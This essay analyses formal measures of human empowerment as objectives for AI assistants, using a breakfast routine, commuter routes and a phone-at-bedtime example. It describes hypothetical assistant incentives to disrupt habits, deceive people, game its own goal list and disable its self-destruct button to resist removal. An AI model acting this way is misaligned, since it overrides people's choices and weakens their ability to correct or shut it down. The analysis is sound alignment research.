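The strike did some good largely because it ended after two days. Larcom and colleagues describe a commuter who always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike, they tried starting from Elverson Road instead. Afterwards they alternated between the two routes for a while, apparently comparing them, and then settled on the new one.

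This commuter's effective empowerment was zero before the strike. While they alternated between routes, it would have been up to 1 bit if nobody could predict which route they would take. It returned to zero once they settled on one, although their journey was now better than before the strike. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would count the settling as a loss and have a reason to close Elverson Road.

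Capacity empowerment doesn't measure the benefit either, because the strike added no new routes. Capacity fell for many people during the strike because most of the stations were shut. An assistant that maximised capacity would have tried to keep the trains running, and the commuter from Sydenham would still be on the old route.

Research on how long habits take to form allows a rough estimate of how much people would lose if a routine were disrupted repeatedly. In the earlier kitchen calculation, Ines lost 0.39 of a bowl of porridge a day when everything was moved. Suppose that each move wipes out her habit, which then recovers along the curve from Lally and colleagues' study, reaching 95% of full strength in 66 days, and that her daily loss shrinks in proportion.

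| How often everything moves | Average strength of her habit | Lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 94% in the first year | 9 bowls of porridge, then nothing |
| Every 66 days | 68% | 45 bowls |
| Every 30 days | 45% | 78 bowls |
| Every week | 14% | 122 bowls |

A single move could easily be worth the loss of nine bowls. Suppose it has a one in twenty chance of leading Ines to a breakfast she likes better, about the same as the commuters' chance of finding a better route. Over four years, the move makes up for the loss on average if the new breakfast beats porridge by at least 0.12 of a bowl a day. With monthly moves, she loses about 0.21 of a bowl every day for as long as they continue. The first move might introduce her to shakshuka, but by the tenth she has tried all four breakfasts many times and has nothing left to discover. If she comes to prefer shakshuka, the next move disrupts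 that habit too.

The assistant loses nothing by carrying on, and if moving the cupboards is free, its best schedule is every night.

These figures depend heavily on how quickly she forms habits. Across the range of times in Lally and colleagues' study, a single move could lose her anywhere from 2 to 33 bowls. The assumption that a move wipes out the habit may also be too pessimistic. When Wood and colleagues planned their study of transfer students, they also asked about breakfast, but could not work out exactly which features of the setting prompted people to eat it. Time of day was a common cue. If the time of day prompts Ines to make porridge, she may search the cupboards until she finds the oats. The assistant would then have to interfere with when she gets up, and so with her sleep.

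An occasional shock can still be useful. London had major strikes in 2007, 2009 and 2010, yet commuters still had better routes to find in 2014. One reason may be that about a quarter of the city's working-age population had arrived since the last of those strikes. Circumstances also change, so a breakfast that suited Ines at 25 may not suit her at 50.

An assistant could keep the useful part of the strike by suggesting that she try something else for a week, then letting her choose whichever breakfast she prefers. It would have to learn from how much she likes her choice, which neither formula measures.

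## Measures of power that treat routines differently

Effective empowerment drops when Ines settles on porridge as her one breakfast, but some other measures of power do not. Her breakfast habit is a fair test of those measures.

### Influence over things nobody wants

The simplest fix is to go back to measuring capacity, which is 2 bits in her kitchen whatever she eats. But capacity also counts pointless influence, which is why a board of seven useless switches scored higher than a person's four goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how severe this problem can get.

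In the paper's example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms off a hall, and the assistant can make either the doors or the switches work. If the switches work, at each of three moves she can flip any one of them or wait. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits, but she never gets into a room. If the doors work, she can enter any room at the first, second or third move, or stay in the hall. That gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, although she is certain to reach the room she wants.

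With N rooms, m switches and T moves, the switches give T log₂(m + 1) bits and the doors give log₂(NT + 1) bits. The switches give more whenever they outnumber the rooms, and the difference grows without limit as one adds switches or moves. Ordinary homes are like this too. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not about the position of each dust particle.

A designer could fix this case by leaving the switches out of the description of the world, so that flipping one no longer counts as making a difference. But the designer would then be deciding which differences matter to the person, and empowerment was appealing because it didn't require anyone to decide that.

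Goal revelation, the information that a person's behaviour gives about her goal, would lead an assistant to choose the doors, which score 2 bits while the alternative scores zero. But it has a different flaw, which is that it ignores whether she gets what she wants. In another example from the same paper, a person has two possible goals, and the system she is using delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. An observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal. If someone swaps the connections, so that asking for either thing can only bring the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, although the person never gets what she wants. An assistant that brought Ines tea whenever she asked for coffee, and coffee whenever she asked for tea, would score as well as one that got both right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of whether people attain their goals can guarantee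 anything about the power those people keep, though they do not consider any of these measures a safe objective on its own.

### Counting the goals she could reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose *capability-based power*, which measures how many possible goals a person could reach, and how reliably, if she pursued them. The assistant estimates her chances of reaching each goal on a list of possible goals if that goal were hers, without guessing which goal she has.

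Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, defines the capability C for a goal g in a situation s by a recursion:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything ends in s and the goal does not hold.
- C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next situations s′, in every other case.

C is therefore the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced by the discount factor γ for every step it takes. Her power is

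log₂ of the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all the goals g on the list

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more than unreliable control. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, where each coin decides between a different pair of outcomes, can give any one of four outcomes a probability of one half. At ζ = 1 she would also have 1 bit, but at ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives her 0 bits. The later paper favours ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, with complete control over four outcomes scoring 2 bits and pure chance among them scoring −2.

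In this section's examples γ is 1 unless stated, so only the probabilities matter. Suppose Ines makes porridge every morning because she always wants it, and would make eggs if she wanted eggs. Each of her four capabilities is 1, so her power is 2 bits, but her effective empowerment is zero. Capability-based power depends on what she would do if she wanted something else, so being predictable doesn't reduce it.

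The measure also separates the three women who take a phone to bed on nine evenings in ten and a book on the tenth.

| Person | Gets the phone if she wants it | Gets the book if she wants it | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, who takes what she wants | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Her sister, who mostly takes the phone regardless | 90% | 10% | −0.29 bits |
| Her sister, with the phone shut in the kitchen | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
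| The flatmate, who always takes the unwanted one | 0% | 0% | minus infinity |

The third row is the most encouraging. Leaving the phone in the kitchen cuts the sister's capacity to zero but raises her capability-based power. It would rise further if she could keep the phone within reach and pick up whichever she wanted. (The 2026 paper avoids infinite scores by requiring every state to satisfy some goal, so that the state a person is already in counts as one success. This raises all four scores and leaves their order the same.)

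The assistant needs a model of how each woman would act given each goal, and the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of that model. A record of what she did is not enough, because the four rows depend on what she would do under goals she may rarely have.

The evidence from simulations is slight. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door kept a simulated person from part of the map, and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This was useful to the person, even though the robot had no information about which square was their goal. But the simulated person had no routine, so the experiment did not test whether the robot would disrupt one.

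### A habit that ignores what she wants

The 2025 paper is unusual in this field because its model of people includes habits. In each situation, the person acts out of habit with probability ν and deliberates with probability 1 − ν:

probability of an action = ν × its probability under her default policy + (1 − ν) × its probability when she deliberates

When she deliberates she is noisily rational, with consistency β. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that Ines always makes the breakfast she wants when she deliberates, and always makes porridge when she acts out of habit. If she wants porridge, she gets it either way, so that capability is 1. If she wants eggs, toast or shakshuka, she gets it only when she deliberates, with probability 1 − ν. At ζ = 2, her power is

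log₂ [1 + 3(1 − ν)²]

This is 2 bits at ν = 0, 0.81 bits at ν = 0.5 and 0.04 bits at ν = 0.9, so a rigid habit still reduces her power.

To estimate the habit weight ν, the assistant needs mornings on which Ines wanted something other than porridge. The share of all mornings on which she eats porridge is not enough, because someone who has it every day may have a ν of zero if she wants it every day. The researchers in the cinema created a comparable situation by handing out stale popcorn. If Ines said on twenty evenings that she would like eggs the next day, and then made porridge on four of those mornings, her ν would be about 0.2 and her power about 1.55 bits.

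In Heitzig and Potham's model, the default policy can depend on what the person wants, and habits that vary with the goal do not reduce a person's power. If Ines reaches without thinking for the bread when she is in a hurry and for the oats when she is cold, her habits lead to the same choices as deliberation would, and her power is 2 bits at any ν. The psychology of habit allows for this indirectly, since wanting eggs can take her to the fridge, where she meets a different cue.

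Even a rigid habit can be better than deliberating. Suppose that when Ines deliberates, she gets the breakfast she wants only with probability q. Deliberating every morning gives her log₂(4q²) bits and an unbreakable porridge habit gives her zero, so the habit scores higher when q is below one half. Such a q would be unusually low on an ordinary morning, but it is plausible for someone who has been up all night with a baby. The experiment in which stressed people earned more by sticking to their usual choice is consistent with habits being better when people deliberate badly.

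### What an assistant would do about it

Heitzig and Potham point out that β can vary between situations, which gives the assistant an incentive to steer people towards those where β is higher. Many of the effects are welcome, such as clearer information and fewer interruptions. But ν can also vary between situations in their model, so the assistant has the same kind of reason to steer Ines away from places where habit takes over, such as her own kitchen at half past seven.

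Consider again the assistant that moves everything overnight. If Ines then picks at random, she gets what she wants a quarter of the time, and her power is −2 bits. Effective empowerment gave the same behaviour its full 2 bits. An assistant that maximises capability-based power therefore gains nothing by merely confusing her. It gains if the move makes her stop and think, and if she then chooses well enough. The condition is

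4q² > 1 + 3(1 − ν)²

If ν is 0.5, she must get the right breakfast more than 66% of the time after the move for it to raise her score. If ν is 0.9, 51% is enough. If ν is zero, no value of q is high enough. Someone who would make eggs if she wanted them can keep her porridge routine undisturbed, but a strong, rigid habit is open to disruption.

That would be reasonable if a rigid habit always kept her from what she wanted, but the formula gives shakshuka the same weight as porridge even if she never wants it. Suppose ν is 0.9 and she has wanted porridge every morning for ten years. The assistant could still gain nearly 2 bits by breaking her habit, even though it has never kept her from a breakfast she wanted.

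*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions, as a possible remedy, replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely she is to hold each goal. If she wants porridge on 97% of mornings and each of the others on 1%, breaking the habit gains at most 0.04 bits. The assistant would then leave her alone unless she was almost certain to choose correctly afterwards. But to set the weights, it would again have to infer her goals.

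Both papers combine the power of several people in a way that favours whoever has the least, to stop an assistant from concentrating power in a few hands. With the 2025 paper's setting, no gain to one other person who starts with at least as much power can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. This would protect bystanders, whom other empowerment assistants have harmed in simulation. But it also directs the assistant's attention to people with rigid habits, because they score as nearly powerless. In a shared household, an autistic flatmate who needs the same breakfast every day could become the assistant's main focus. On the later paper's formula with the same setting, a small increase for someone with 0.04 bits of power counts almost four times as much as the same increase for someone with 2 bits.

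Some of the assistant's other incentives would protect routines. In the 2025 model, the person plans for the worst that the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. They describe a person with two buttons who wants a robot to do one of two tasks. If the robot commits itself in advance to what each button does, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If it plans its responses secretly, she can only press at random and has −1 bit. For the same reason, an assistant that might move the oats at any time makes it harder for Ines to plan breakfast, even in weeks when it leaves them alone. The assistant therefore has a reason to promise not to move them.

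The assistant would also accept decisions that a capacity maximiser resists. If Ines tells it to give away her toaster, it may check that she means it, because people sometimes give orders by mistake, but it eventually obeys. In the later paper's example, where one order in ten is a mistake and the discount factor is 0.99, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. The assistant's obedience depends on the list of goals including one that Ines attains by giving the toaster away.

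A person might find it harder to get rid of the assistant itself. In another example, she has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant leaves its pause button working if the chance that she will press it is below about one in eleven at each step, but it disables its self-destruct button unless she is very unlikely to press it.

Lost skill also doesn't lower the measure as long as the assistant works. If the assistant will cook any of the four breakfasts on request, Ines has 2 bits even if she can no longer cook. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume that it may break down. If she can no longer cook and the assistant fails on one morning in twenty, her power falls to 1.85 bits, so the assistant has a modest reason to keep her in practice.

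The 2026 paper drops the habit weight from its main theory, which accepts any model of how a person would act given a goal. The mixture of habit and deliberation still appears in an appendix as one possible model, with the remark about steering people towards a higher β. The worked examples assume people who are noisily rational or who make occasional random mistakes, so none of them has a habit. Rigid habits would still lower the score, because if a person makes porridge even when she wants eggs, any accurate model of her will assign a low probability to her getting eggs.

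### Six breakfasts or forty

More choice can reduce capability-based power. Heitzig and Potham consider a noisily rational person without habits who chooses among k actions, each of which attains a different goal. Her chance of picking the right one is

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

All k goals have the same capability, so her power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. An extra option increases the first term and decreases the second, because it is one more thing she could pick by mistake. The two effects balance at

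k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

At β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4.

| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Capability-based power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 40 | 16% | 0.02 bits | 5.32 bits |

On these figures, a kitchen with forty breakfasts to choose from gives Ines hardly more power than a kitchen with one. An assistant that maximises capacity would keep stocking the cupboard, while one that maximises capability-based power would remove most of the food.

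If the same person also makes porridge out of habit half the time, the best number of breakfast options falls to four, and four options give her only 0.15 bits more than one. The assistant therefore has less reason to offer variety to people with strong habits, but it still has a reason to weaken those habits.

The formula probably exaggerates how much a full cupboard harms someone with a routine, because it treats every packet as a possible distraction whenever the person deliberates. In the travel experiment, people with strong habits looked at fewer alternatives, so most of Ines's forty breakfasts could stay in the cupboard for years without confusing her.

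### A routine as one of the goals

So far each goal has been a particular breakfast on the table. But Ines may also like how her mornings go, cooking for herself at the stove with the radio news on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow for this by defining a goal as a set of *trajectories*, or whole sequences of states. Their examples include never entering a certain room and eating an apple after finishing the coffee. "Keep my mornings as they are" is the same kind of goal, and once it is on the list of goals, being able to keep a routine counts as power.

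Suppose Ines has a ν of 0.5, and her list contains the four breakfasts and the whole morning exactly as usual. While the kitchen stays as it is, she can be sure of the usual morning if she wants it, so the sum inside the logarithm rises from 1.75 to 2.75. If the assistant moves everything, she loses that capability. The move raises her score only if she gets the right breakfast more than 83% of the time afterwards, whereas the threshold was 66% when her list contained only the breakfasts.

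This addition also gives the assistant a reason not to take over the cooking uninvited. If it makes the porridge before she comes downstairs, she still gets her porridge but loses her usual routine of making it. If it cooks only when she asks, she can choose between making the porridge herself and having it made for her.

Capability depends on what a person could do if she wanted to, so listing a routine does not commit anyone to it. The sister's list could include both using a phone and reading a book in bed every night, and the assistant would have a reason to keep both routines possible.

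Discounting biases this measure against routines, because a person attains the goal of keeping something up only when the period ends, but attains a goal such as trying shakshuka as soon as she tries it. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the capability for thirty unchanged mornings is at most 0.74, while the capability for shakshuka tomorrow can be 0.99. After squaring, these contribute 0.55 and 0.98 to the sum. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set the factor to 1 in their worked examples, which removes the bias. Their definition also covers only a fixed period, so a goal can be to keep mornings unchanged for a month but not permanently.

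Somebody has to put the routine on the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about people in general, to avoid collecting data about individuals. Such a list would probably include a hot breakfast but not this pan and this radio programme. The designer could add an entry for everyone, such as "things stay as they are", or Ines could add her own. Leaving it to the assistant would be unwise because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn, an assistant that maximises this kind of power can game the choice of goals. For instance, it could favour goals that are easy to achieve.

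How the list divides up goals also matters. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges in an appendix that goals can distort the score if they appear in many more variations than others. Twenty egg recipes would easily outweigh one entry for the usual morning. The appendix also offers an alternative without a list, which treats every possible continuation of the present as a goal. This automatically includes Ines's routine, but a month of choosing among four breakfasts has 4³⁰ possible sequences, about a billion billion, and porridge every day is just one of them. Making it impossible would lower the assistant's score by almost nothing. To protect the routine, someone must decide that it deserves more weight than an arbitrary sequence of eggs and toast.

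### Judging by a person's own values

None of these measures requires the assistant to be honest. The 2026 paper accepts that when the truth would leave people less able to attain their goals, an assistant maximising capability-based power might give them false beliefs about how others will behave. That would be disempowering by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, which counts a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

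This definition does not depend on predictability. Eating porridge every day does not disempower Ines if she knows what she is eating and it fits what she cares about. Her sister, who values a good night's sleep but picks up her phone anyway, is disempowered to some extent even without an assistant.

Neither a change in behaviour nor the loss of a skill counts in itself as a loss of empowerment. In the study's example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is no less empowered. Losing a skill matters only if it was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging it by one's own values or acting on those values. By this standard, a teenager who never learns to make porridge would probably be no less empowered, unless she values looking after herself.

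How the assistant ends a routine therefore matters more than whether it does. If it tells Ines, falsely, that the shop has recalled her oats, it distorts her beliefs. If it pressures her into thinking that people with fixed breakfasts are wasting their lives, it distorts her value judgements. If it just moves the oats, it disempowers her only if what she does next conflicts with her values. The study treats values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, as thrift might guide Ines. Liking porridge is a shallow preference, so this condition gives her habit little protection.

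The definition protects other routines better. Suppose she writes to her mother every Sunday in much the same words. An assistant that took over predictable text would write the letter for her, even though she may need to write it herself. The study found that some people regretted sending messages an AI system had drafted for them, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

On its own, though, a value-based definition would permit a great deal, because it concerns what happens to a person and not what she is able to do. The researchers argue that even a prisoner can be empowered within a situation. An assistant that threw out everything except the oats, milk and salt would reduce both capacity and capability-based power to zero, but on this definition it would not disempower Ines as long as she knew about it and porridge suited her values.

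It is also hard to turn into a training objective. The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, but they mostly assessed the potential for disempowerment, because they often could not see what people valued or did afterwards. Asking people whether they liked a conversation is a poor substitute, because among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. An assistant trained on Ines's approval at half past seven might learn to tell her what to eat, which she might well enjoy at the time.
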